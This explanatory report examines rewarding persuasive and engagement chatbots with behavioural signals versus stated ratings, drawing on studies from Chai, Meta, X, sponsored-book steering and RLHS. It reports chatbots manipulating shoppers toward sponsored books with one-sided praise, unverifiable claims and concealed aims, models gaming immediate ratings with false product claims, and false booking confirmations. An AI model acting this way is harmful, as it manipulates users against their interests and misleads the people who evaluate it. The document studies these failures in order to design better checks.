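Companies that run chatbots for entertainment can see how long users stay and whether they return. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested rewards based on such behaviour at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters. They trained three reward models on different behaviours and used each for best-of-n selection with the same language model. For 30 days, new users talked to a chatbot that used either one of these reward models or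 none.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most kept the fewest extra users. The difference in retention between the first two rows is about twice the combined uncertainty of the two figures, so it is probably real. If the company had chosen a reward by conversation length, it would have kept about half as many extra users as with the second reward and less than half as many as with the third.

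Behaviour also depends on things other than the text. In the same research, adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%. A developer who compares a fast model with a slow one could easily mistake the effect of speed for the effect of better writing.

Retention is slow and expensive to measure, so companies look for faster signals that predict it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta chose "love" reactions, a stated signal, partly for this reason. New users who gave "love" reactions to a 10-percentage-point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

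This correlation is across users, however, so it may only show that enthusiastic people both send hearts and come back. The model trained hardest to collect hearts used the word "bye" in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.7%, because users often send a heart to close a conversation. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues don't report whether the trained models kept more users.

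Averages can also hide losses among particular users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a change to Pinterest's recommendation system that penalised recommendations users viewed only superficially. Engagement with the home page improved overall, but longer measurement showed that retention fell among less committed users. The change also drew activity away from other parts of the site.

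### Comparing the two signals directly

The ideal experiment would train one copy of a persuasive model on a stated signal and another on a behavioural signal, then compare how many people each gets to donate or buy. A brief search found no such published experiment. The closest is probably another test by Irvine and colleagues, although it concerns engagement rather than persuasion.

Chai asks users to rate some replies from one to four stars. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two, three or four stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, 9.8% and 1.2%, respectively. The reward for continuing the conversation lengthened conversations by 51% in a test with 12 million training examples, but by only about 9% in a test with 125,000.

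The 51% increase is weak evidence that behaviour is the better signal, because conversation length is almost exactly what that reward model learned to predict. The ratings also had little room to distinguish good replies, since 84% of them were already four stars. Irvine and colleagues didn't report retention for the rating models. Those models might also have retained users well, because the reward for not asking for a different reply did so while lengthening conversations by only 3.6%, a smaller increase than two of the rating models achieved.

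### What a behavioural reward probably favours

No experiment has isolated the tactics a persuasive model would learn if it were rewarded for donations or purchases. The likely answers are inferred from how such rewards work and from the cases above.

A model rewarded only when people give gets full reward for persuading a sympathetic listener to act, but none for partly changing a hostile listener's mind. This reward should therefore favour asking for small commitments, helping people plan when and how to give, and making the next step easy. This fits the petition experiments, where planning and commitments produced more signatures than facts did. It also fits Javo's tendency to propose a next step and the 1688 agent's offers of a trial.

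The same reward could favour pressuring people as they decide, especially if only quick decisions count. The 1688 test counted a sale only if it happened within seven days of the last contact. Suppose 100 merchants would each buy within three months anyway, and a false "offer ends tonight" moves 20 of those purchases into the first week. The agent gets credit for 20 extra sales, although the total after three months is unchanged. A control group wouldn't reveal this unless the developer followed both groups for longer.

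Auditors found pressure tactics such as false urgency in only 0.01% of Javo's messages. But Javo's developer had instructed it not to use them and filtered its replies, so this is weak evidence about what a model rewarded for sales would learn without those safeguards.

A behavioural reward can also teach a model to favour people who were already inclined to act, if the model has any influence over whom it talks to. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a language model that ranks potential customers for human sales staff. Its developers retrain it every month on who bought within 30 days, which about 1.5% of people do.

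Suppose a charity's model can choose between two lists of 100 people. On the first, 30 people would give without being contacted and 32 would give if contacted. On the second, contact would raise the number from 5 to 15. A reward for total gifts favours the first list, even though contacting the second would bring in five times as many extra donors.

A chatbot that has to talk to every visitor can't raise its reward by seeking out generous people, and under reinforcement learning the generous visitors mostly add noise. But it can favour them if the developer lets it decide whom to message first, how long to persist, or when to give up on someone.

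## Does an observed choice show that the person was well served?

When a model is rewarded for sales or donations, every additional sale or donation counts as a success. This may suit the seller or the charity, but it suits the customer or donor only if people's choices are a reliable guide to what is good for them.

### The case for trusting choices

Economists usually judge how well off people are by looking at what they choose. If someone is offered a crime novel or a memoir and picks the novel, an economist infers that they prefer it and would be worse off with the memoir. Nobody else has to decide what is good for them. A real choice also means giving something up, which removes many of the biases that affect surveys.

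Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two versions of the view that welfare should be judged by people's choices. In one, choices are evidence of a person's underlying aims. In the other, which they prefer, choices deserve respect simply because the person made them. They argue that economists who abandon choice as a guide must either impose their own judgement or measure well-being directly, and that it is unclear whether anyone can do that.

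People choose differently depending on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. Bernheim and Rangel therefore propose a cautious rule. Roughly, option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose someone gives £5 when a form suggests £5, but gives nothing when the form suggests no amount. They choose each option over the other in one of the two cases, so neither option counts as better for them under the rule.

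The same problem arises when people change their minds over time. Someone may plan on Monday to save £20 on Friday, then spend it that day. Some economists would trust Monday's choice because the person made it away from temptation. Others would trust Friday's because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't show which view is right.

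Their approach lets an analyst ignore choices made in situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", such as a purchase prompted by a false "offer ends tonight". But the analyst first has to decide what counts as manipulation, and purchase records don't contain that information.

### When people do more than they want to

Suppose a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model of online browsing in which the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can measure only how long they stay.

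Each user has a reflective side, which enjoys the content until it has had enough, and an impulsive side, which sometimes carries on regardless. The model then gives

average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | Chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more |
| p | Chance, after each item, that the impulsive side carries on regardless |
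| v | Average value of an item while the reflective side wants it |
| W | Value of what the user could have been doing instead |

Users stay away altogether if they expect a negative net benefit. The results below are for different kinds of content, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
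| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as users will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A platform can double the time users spend by making its content more interesting or by making it more compulsive. The first change doubles the benefit to users and the second removes it, but the platform observes the same increase in use either way. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only compulsiveness can vary, the setting that keeps users longest always leaves them with no net benefit, and they quit if the content becomes any more compulsive.

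Engagement can sometimes indicate benefit, because content that appeals to a person's impulses may also be content they value on reflection. In that case, viewing and benefit can rise together up to a point.

A company could track whether users come back, but this would catch only the worst cases. In the third row of the table, users get a fifth of the original benefit and still return. In tests at Chai Research, the reward that lengthened conversations most kept the fewest extra users, which shows that retention can reveal a problem that conversation length hides. But the tests don't show that the users who stayed were better off.

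The model also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones, while Bernheim and Rangel leave open whether they are. Even so, the model applies fairly naturally to a charity's chatbot. Some people give £1 because they have thought about it and want to help, and others do so to end an awkward conversation, but the charity's records show the same gift.

### Choices the persuader helped to cause

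Revealed preference works best when people act on preferences they already have. A persuasive model tries to change those preferences, or the beliefs behind them, just before people act. If a reader arrives wanting a crime novel and a chatbot talks them into buying a memoir, the purchase shows that they wanted the memoir by the end of the conversation, but it is weak evidence that the memoir suits what they wanted at the start.

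Measuring treatment effects doesn't show whether people were well served, because the extra choices a model causes are the ones people's earlier preferences support least. A chatbot that finds people better books and one that pushes worse books could have the same effect on sales.

Persuasion doesn't make every later choice suspect, however. In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, what people know about the options is part of the choice they face. If the chatbot truthfully tells the reader that their favourite crime writer wrote the memoir, the reader is better informed, which is a good reason to trust the later choice. If the chatbot only describes the memoir more warmly than the novel, the reader learns nothing new, and the two choices simply conflict. Most sales conversations probably include both kinds of persuasion.

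### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer shoppers and whether the shoppers stand by their choices. In two experiments in January and February 2026, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly designated as "sponsored" a fifth of the books each person saw.

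Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books at the top of the results. The others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One of the chatbot's four versions showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books. Of these, one had no further instructions, one came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one was told to hide what it was doing.

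Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. After the researchers told them about the experiment and which books were sponsored, participants could choose again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book over $1 | Change in keeping once told | Had noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 33.1% | −1.2 pp (not significant) | 11.7% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 30.3% | −3.2 pp | 10.7% |
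| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 37.6% | −5.2 pp | 22.3% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | −5.0 pp | 39.9% |
| Persuading chatbot hiding its aim | 40.7% | 38.2% | −5.2 pp | 14.6% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the search page had little or no effect. People using the neutral chatbot did not pick sponsored books significantly more often than people using the search page, which suggests that the attempt to persuade, rather than the chat format, made the difference. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

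The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison is also less reliable than the others because the labelled version ran about two weeks later, in the second experiment.

People rated their overall experience higher with the chatbots (4.03 to 4.16 on a five-point scale) than with the search page (3.85). But they were no more confident that their book was a good fit, with averages between 3.76 and 3.85 in every group. The neutral chatbot and the persuading chatbot without labels both scored 4.16 for experience, so rewarding models for these ratings would not have discouraged the steering.

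### Sound choices or manipulated ones?

Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuaded readers had come to want their books. These readers kept their books about as often as everyone else, and most of those who had kept a book still did so after learning about the steering. If the chatbot had pressured them into accepting books they didn't want, they should have readily taken the dollar.

The steering may also have done readers little harm. Each of the chatbot's searches returned the five books closest to the request, one of which was sponsored. If a reader would have enjoyed any of the five about equally, persuasion changed which author got the sale without making the reader much worse off.

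The results also support a less favourable reading. At least 34 in every 100 people who used the persuading chatbot chose a sponsored book that they wouldn't have chosen with the neutral one. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so it didn't indicate which book suited them. Fewer than a quarter noticed any bias.

The 5-point drop after the explanation also understates how often people who had kept their book changed their minds, because it is a share of everyone, and most people had already taken the cash. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after talking to the unlabelled persuading chatbot, 26 (17%) switched to the dollar after the explanation, compared with 10 of 133 (8%) who had used the search page. Some of the 152 had chosen books that weren't sponsored. If people with sponsored books were as likely to keep them as everyone else, and all 26 who switched had sponsored books,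 then 28% of those who had kept a sponsored book switched.

Some of them may have switched only because the deception annoyed them, so their switching doesn't prove that they thought the book was a poor choice. But people who had seen labels throughout switched at nearly the same rate, so they apparently learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

The test's main weakness is that it compares the book with $1 rather than with the book the person would have chosen without the steering. Suppose someone would have found a book worth $1.90 to them, but the chatbot steers them to one worth $1.10. They keep it, so the test doesn't detect the 80 cents they lost. Large losses should still have pushed some books below $1 and lowered the keep rate, but the persuading chatbot's keep rate was 4.6 points higher than the search page's, with a confidence interval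 from −4.7 to 13.8. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the chatbot didn't leave large numbers of people with books they didn't want, but not that the steering was harmless.

People also decided to keep the book soon after the chatbot had praised it, so their choice isn't independent evidence that the book suited them. Asking them weeks later whether they had enjoyed it would have given better evidence. The researchers didn't do this, and because of practical problems after the experiment, they paid people the price of the e-book instead of supplying it.

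Stated intentions would have been a poor substitute for observed choices. In every group, people's average rating of how likely they were to read the book within a month was above 4.2 out of 5. Yet about two thirds gave up the book for $1, although the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40.

### Manipulation without a bad outcome

So far, the question has been whether people ended up with a book that suited them. Akbulut and colleagues separate such outcomes from whether the model treated people fairly along the way. In their account, a model persuades rationally when it is open about its goal and gives people facts and reasons they can weigh for themselves. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They consider manipulation a harm in itself, even if it fails or leaves the person no worse off. The European Union's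 AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

A reader who loves the sponsored memoir may still have been manipulated, by Akbulut and colleagues' definition. The transcripts show how the chatbots behaved. Salvi and colleagues had three language models label the tactics in each book description, and counted a tactic only if all three agreed. The table shows how much more often the unlabelled persuading chatbot used each tactic for one kind of book than for the other.

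| Tactic | Used more for | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | Sponsored books | 96 pp |
| Linking the book to the reader's tastes | Sponsored books | 65 pp |
| Plausible claims that the catalogue couldn't confirm | Sponsored books | 43 pp |
| Claims that the catalogue showed to be false | Sponsored books | 3 pp |
| Caveats and warnings | Other books | 55 pp |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | Other books | 42 pp |

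People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had warned them about the alternatives or described those books without enthusiasm. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that these tactics caused the choices. Even if each warning was accurate, the advice could still have been misleading, because the chatbot chose which books to warn about based on sponsorship. A fact-checker who looked only for false claims would have missed most of these tactics.

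The labelled chatbot is harder to classify. It was open about promoting some books, but it used nearly the same tactics, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A developer can't detect manipulation from its results either. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how often the model changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Because a model may manipulate people and still sell little, or sell a lot by giving good advice, someone has to examine the conversations.

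### When the effect fades

If people express a view at the end of a conversation but no longer hold it some months later, what they said may be little evidence of what they really think. In the September 2026 follow-up to Hackenburg and colleagues' comparisons of AI and human persuaders, 2,782 people rated their policy opinions again. The table shows how much of the effect remained.

| Persuader | Effect straight after | Effect months later |
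|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| People | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |

By the follow-up, most of the change had disappeared. The Save the Children conversations also had no detectable effect on people's later gifts, and the AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 percentage points to 1.4 (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0). The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and only some of the original participants took part, although people who had talked to an AI about policy were as likely to return as those who had talked to a person.

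Fading is ambiguous evidence about whether the conversations served people well. Someone who trusts the later opinion will think the AI temporarily pushed people away from their settled views, while someone who trusts the earlier one can reply that people had the facts fresh in their minds then and have since forgotten them. The same disagreement arises over Monday's and Friday's choices.

The fading also doesn't show that the AI manipulated people. Persuasion that people don't examine carefully tends to wear off sooner, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left them less time to think of objections. But the AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, so there is no sign that the AI's persuasion was shallower. A lasting effect isn't necessarily good either, since people can hold a false belief for years.

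The fading of opinion change matters for behavioural rewards because many actions are permanent. A signature or gift at the end of a conversation still counts in full after most of the opinion change behind it has faded. Rewarding a model for such actions therefore does no more to encourage lasting persuasion than rewarding it for changing opinions.

### What people say they want

Behaviour can mislead, so asking people what they want is sometimes better. Much of the evidence comes from social media, where companies rank posts largely by predicting what users will click, share or reply to. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared this kind of ranking with users' own judgements (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

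In February 2023, researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm had selected for the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones (by 0.18). Its political tweets expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its selection also left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so it would score better on time spent even though users liked its choice of political tweets less.

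Milli and colleagues then built a third selection from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection. Following people's considered preferences can thus improve their mood without improving their understanding of politics. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without users seeing more from their own side.

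The third selection is only suggestive, because it drew on about 20 tweets per user and nobody used it as a real feed. Some users may also have said they didn't want angry tweets because they thought they should say so, even though they enjoyed them.

Newer evidence suggests that some kinds of behaviour reflect people's values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They also measured which values appeared in the posts each user could have seen, and which values the algorithm promoted. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted.

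The table shows how closely the values in the posts people responded to matched their own.

| Response | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People probably repost what they agree with but often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which might explain why it promotes posts that clash with users' values. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and the figures for individual responses come from only 961 responses by 149 people. If the pattern holds for persuasion, a signature that requires a name and email address should be a better guide to what someone values than a click or a long conversation.

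Neither study involved a chatbot trying to change anyone's mind. People judged the tweets in a survey, away from their normal scrolling, whereas someone who rates a persuasive chatbot at the end of a conversation is still under its influence. Delaying the rating would reduce that influence but wouldn't correct any false beliefs the chatbot had created. Someone who believes a chatbot's false claim that £1 will vaccinate ten children may still be glad, months later, that they donated.

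## How can the two kinds of signal be combined and checked?

Stated signals are plentiful but biased, while behavioural signals are scarce and often arrive late. A developer who has both can use a little behavioural data to correct a lot of stated data, or use several quick signals to predict a slow one. Neither method stops a model from misleading people, so developers also need separate checks.

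### Predicting a slow outcome from quick ones

Suppose a charity cares about how much people give over the next year but has to choose a message this week. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a method that combines two datasets. One is a new experiment, which records only quick outcomes. The other is a set of older records, which contain both the quick outcomes and the yearly gifts. The charity then takes three steps:

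1. Use the older records to fit a formula that predicts yearly gifts from the quick outcomes.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who got the message with the average for the control group.

The formula might be

predicted yearly gift = £1 + £2 × (says they will give) + £10 × (opens the payment page)

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the message raises stated intentions by 10 percentage points and page openings by 3, its predicted effect is 0.10 × £2 + 0.03 × £10, or 50p per person.

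| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Who gets the message is unrelated to how much they would give, after adjusting for recorded differences | Staff send it to people they expect to be generous |
| Surrogacy | The message affects yearly gifts only through the quick outcomes | It annoys existing donors, who cancel their direct debits |
| Comparability | The same quick outcomes predict the same yearly gifts in both datasets | The records cover regular donors, but the experiment uses paid participants |

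Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend for a persuasive message. Suppose the index predicts a gain of 50p per person, but the message also leads one listener in 100 to cancel a £60 direct debit. The cancellations lose the charity 60p per person, so the message reduces gifts by 10p per person overall. Surrogacy also fails if a message embarrasses people into saying "yes" without making them any keener to give.

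The charity can't detect these failures from the two datasets, because neither contains both the new message and the yearly gifts. Adding more quick outcomes can reduce the problem. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a clickbait advertisement gets many clicks but creates no interest in the product. An index based on clicks alone would overrate the advertisement, but one that also included time spent on the seller's website would probably overrate it less.

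They tested the method on a job training programme in California with nine years of employment data. Using only the first eighteen months of results from one location, and records from three others, they estimated a long-term effect close to the real one. The standard errors were 35% smaller, because the index leaves out variation in the final outcome that the quick outcomes don't predict. But this precision can mislead, since the confidence interval doesn't allow for the possibility that surrogacy fails.

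Technology companies face the same problem when they test changes to their products. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, for instance, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests.

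The exceptions are more relevant to persuasion. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality safeguards from its ranking, including one against clickbait. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more content, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. A chatbot trained to get a quick "yes" is probably closer to these cases than to a typical change at Netflix.

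An index can also stop working once a company optimises for it. One workshop participant described a company that finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it will raise day-7 activity without necessarily raising day-60 activity. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company has to run at least a few long experiments to know whether its index works.

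Even those experiments can make an index look better than it is, because a group that happens to be generous will score highly on both the quick and slow outcomes. Researchers can avoid this by splitting each group at random, measuring the quick outcome in one half and the slow outcome in the other, and checking whether messages that do well in one half also do well in the other.

### Correcting stated answers with a small behavioural sample

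A charity that can measure gifts immediately, but only for a few people, can use *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It predicts the outcome for a large sample, then uses a small sample with real outcomes to measure how wrong the predictions are:

corrected estimate = average prediction in the large sample + average of (actual − predicted) in the small sample

Suppose the charity asks 20,000 people per message whether they would give, and predicts that 40% of those who say "yes" will do so. It also chooses 2,000 of the 20,000 at random and, after they answer, gives each of them £1 that they can donate.

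| | Message explaining what £10 buys | Message making refusal embarrassing |
|---|---|---|
| Say they will give, large sample | 35% | 47% |
| Predicted to give, large sample | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| Predicted to give, small sample | 14.4% | 18.0% |
| Actually give, small sample | 15.4% | 11.0% |
| Correction | +1.0 pp | −7.0 pp |
| Corrected estimate | 15.0% | 11.8% |

The predictions favour the embarrassing message and the corrected estimates favour the explanatory one. This works only because each message has its own correction.

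*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that bad predictions make the corrected estimate less precise but don't bias it. This holds if the predictions come from a model fitted to other data and the small sample is representative of the large one. The second condition would fail if, for example, the charity offered real money only to its regular supporters.

The method removes bias but doesn't save much behavioural data. With an unlimited supply of stated answers and the best possible weighting of them, the small sample is worth

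n / (1 − r²)

people, where n is its actual size and r is the correlation between people's answers and their behaviour. With Sheeran's average correlation of 0.53, 2,000 people are worth about 2,800. At about £3 each for their time and the bonus, they cost £6,000 per message, which is affordable for a few finalists but not for thousands of candidates.

To correct stated answers for messages it hasn't tested, the charity would need to learn how answers relate to gifts across messages. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021) developed a method of this kind in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*. They collect real choices in many situations, ask other people hypothetical questions about the same situations, and fit a formula that predicts the real choices from the answers. They then use the formula to predict choices under untested conditions.

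The questions can cover motives as well as intentions. For example, a charity could ask people how awkward they would feel refusing. If past messages that scored highly on awkwardness brought in fewer gifts than people had promised, the fitted formula would give less weight to promises made when refusing felt awkward.

Bernheim and colleagues tested their method on snacks priced at $0.25 and $0.75. When they used real choices only at the higher price, they predicted the effect of the price difference almost exactly. Predictions from real choices at the lower price were less accurate, because the hypothetical answers at that price didn't cover the full range of answers at the higher one. The method's predictions were also close to the results of a field experiment that tested whether offers to match loans attracted more lenders on a microfinance website. In the snack experiment, standard corrections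 such as asking people to take their answers seriously mostly failed to reduce the bias in hypothetical answers.

The formula has to hold for new messages as well as old ones, and optimisation makes this less likely. If no past message used extreme shame, the charity has no data on how much to discount the promises that shame produces. The developer therefore has to refit the formula as the optimiser finds new kinds of message. *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) points out that learning the bias from a small amount of true data can be harder than learning to predict the outcome directly. Its method assumes the bias has a simple structure, for example that awkwardness and message length account for nearly all of it.

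### Rating advice after seeing the result

Another approach is to ask for the rating later, when people know how their decision turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping chatbots in *RLHS*. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately is partly rating their own prediction of the outcome, which the chatbot can inflate. For example, a customer who is falsely told that a television has 8K resolution may give the chatbot a good rating at first, but not after using the television.

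Waiting for real results would be slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. For each conversation, a large Llama model played the customer, chose whether to buy, was told whether the product met the customer's requirement, and only then judged the chatbot. The researchers trained one version of each chatbot on these hindsight judgements and another on immediate ones. As training on immediate judgements continued, simulated satisfaction rose while the real value to customers fell.

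They then tested both versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot about three products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy one. Value to the customer was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when the cheapest suitable product was £400 scored 0.8.

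| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots equally good. The differences in the other rows are large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the test used only ten shopping scenarios with pre-written replies, and nobody spent their own money.

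Hindsight also works best when the result is easy to verify. A customer can see whether a television has 8K resolution, but a donor can't see whether £10 vaccinated a child, so someone would have to find out and tell them. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator needn't be perfect as long as it isn't given the chatbot's conversation, because the chatbot then can't influence the simulator's errors. But those errors could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice. For example, a simulator that overestimates what a charity achieves would reward the chatbot for recommending that charity.

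People in the experiment who didn't buy anything learned nothing new before giving their second rating. A chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would therefore go unpenalised, much as the booking chatbot did when it discouraged people from travelling.

### Checks on accuracy, disclosure and regret

Neither stated intentions nor donations show whether a chatbot's claims are true. Listeners hardly notice false claims, so a developer has to check them separately. With best-of-n selection, the simplest method is to discard every reply that contains a false claim and choose the highest-scoring reply from the rest.

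Rejecting replies that contain false claims may reduce persuasiveness only modestly. In the most persuasive versions of the political chatbots, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. If errors are independent, a reply with three claims has a 0.7³ ≈ 34% chance of having none, so about 4 of 12 candidates would pass. In the earlier model of best-of-n selection, with σ = 2 pp and ρ = 0.5, choosing from 4 candidates instead of 12 lowers the expected gain from 1.6 to 1.0 pp. This assumes that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, as the political experiments suggest. The loss would be smaller with a more accurate model, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders in their study.

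However, a strict accuracy check gives a model an incentive to make claims that nobody can check. It also wouldn't stop a chatbot from giving accurate warnings about every book except the sponsored one. Disclosing who is paying and what the chatbot is meant to achieve partly addresses these problems. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive, and labels on sponsored books had no clear effect on what people chose.

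To measure regret, a developer could contact a random sample of customers or donors some weeks later, tell them the relevant facts, and offer them their money back. Comparing refund rates between versions of the chatbot would show which one leaves more people regretting their choice. The table gives estimates of what each check would have caught in the systems covered earlier.

| System | Accuracy check | Disclosure | Measure of regret |
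|---|---|---|---|
| Llama selecting replies that change political opinions | The extra false claims | Probably little | Little, unless listeners learned which claims were false |
| Sales pitches trained on simulated shoppers | The invented silicone watch case | Nothing about the material | The watch case, if real customers could return it |
| Booking chatbot trained on approval | The false confirmations, but not the discouragement | The failed booking, if the chatbot had to report errors | The false confirmations, but not the discouragement |
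| Therapy chatbot that encouraged drug use in 2% of users | Little, since most of the harm was in the advice | Little | The harm, but only with separate results for those users |
| Chatbots instructed to promote sponsored books | The few false claims | The sponsorship, but not the one-sided advice | Some of it, since some people gave up their book once told about the steering |

A developer should keep at least one of these checks out of the reward. If the chatbot's reward depends on refunds, the chatbot may learn to make people feel guilty about asking for them, and the refund rate will no longer be a good measure of regret.

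### Testing whether a model can move people to act

Safety evaluators often measure persuasion by how far a conversation changes people's opinions. This can underestimate the effect of a model that prompts people who already agree to act. In the petition experiments, most of the effect on signing was among existing supporters, whose opinions barely changed.

Evaluators also have to choose which instructions to test, and they usually want the ones that make the model most persuasive. In the same experiments, choosing by opinion change would have led them to pick the strategy of giving information about the issue, which was the least effective at getting signatures. Opinion change can also overstate a model's effect on behaviour, since a model that is very good at changing opinions about pig farming may get few people to act.

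Behavioural tests need more participants. For a yes-or-no action, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level requires

people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who act in each group. The costs below assume two groups at £3 per person.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% against 35% | about 1,400 | £8,000 |
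| 30% against 32% | about 8,400 | £50,000 |
| 2% against 2.5% | about 13,800 | £83,000 |

Measuring opinions precisely takes fewer people than measuring donations, partly because researchers can adjust for what each person thought beforehand. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparisons with professional canvassers, the margin of error was 1.6 percentage points for opinions and 3.4 for donations, with about 1,000 canvasser conversations in each. The donation test would have needed roughly four times as many people to match the precision of the opinion test. The AI's lead in donations was so large that the lower precision didn't matter, but it would matter when comparing two similar models.

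Researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot could talk people out of their savings. Akbulut and colleagues say it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they used small bonuses and fictional funds, supplements and non-profits, and explained the deception afterwards. Evaluators therefore have to extrapolate from a £1 gift or a $3 bonus, and people may be much more careful with larger sums.

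The tests are also somewhat artificial. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the model, while a real customer could leave after one. They barred participants in the policy experiments from leaving the browser window, so that nobody could look up the invented non-profits. This restriction was necessary for the experiment but removed one of the main ways people protect themselves from false claims. Simulated participants aren't an easy substitute, because the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people.

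### How rules and safety frameworks define manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, including ones that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques doesn't require intent, since it covers those with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. There must also be significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, so a change of belief alone is not enough, nor is a change of behaviour that does little damage. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

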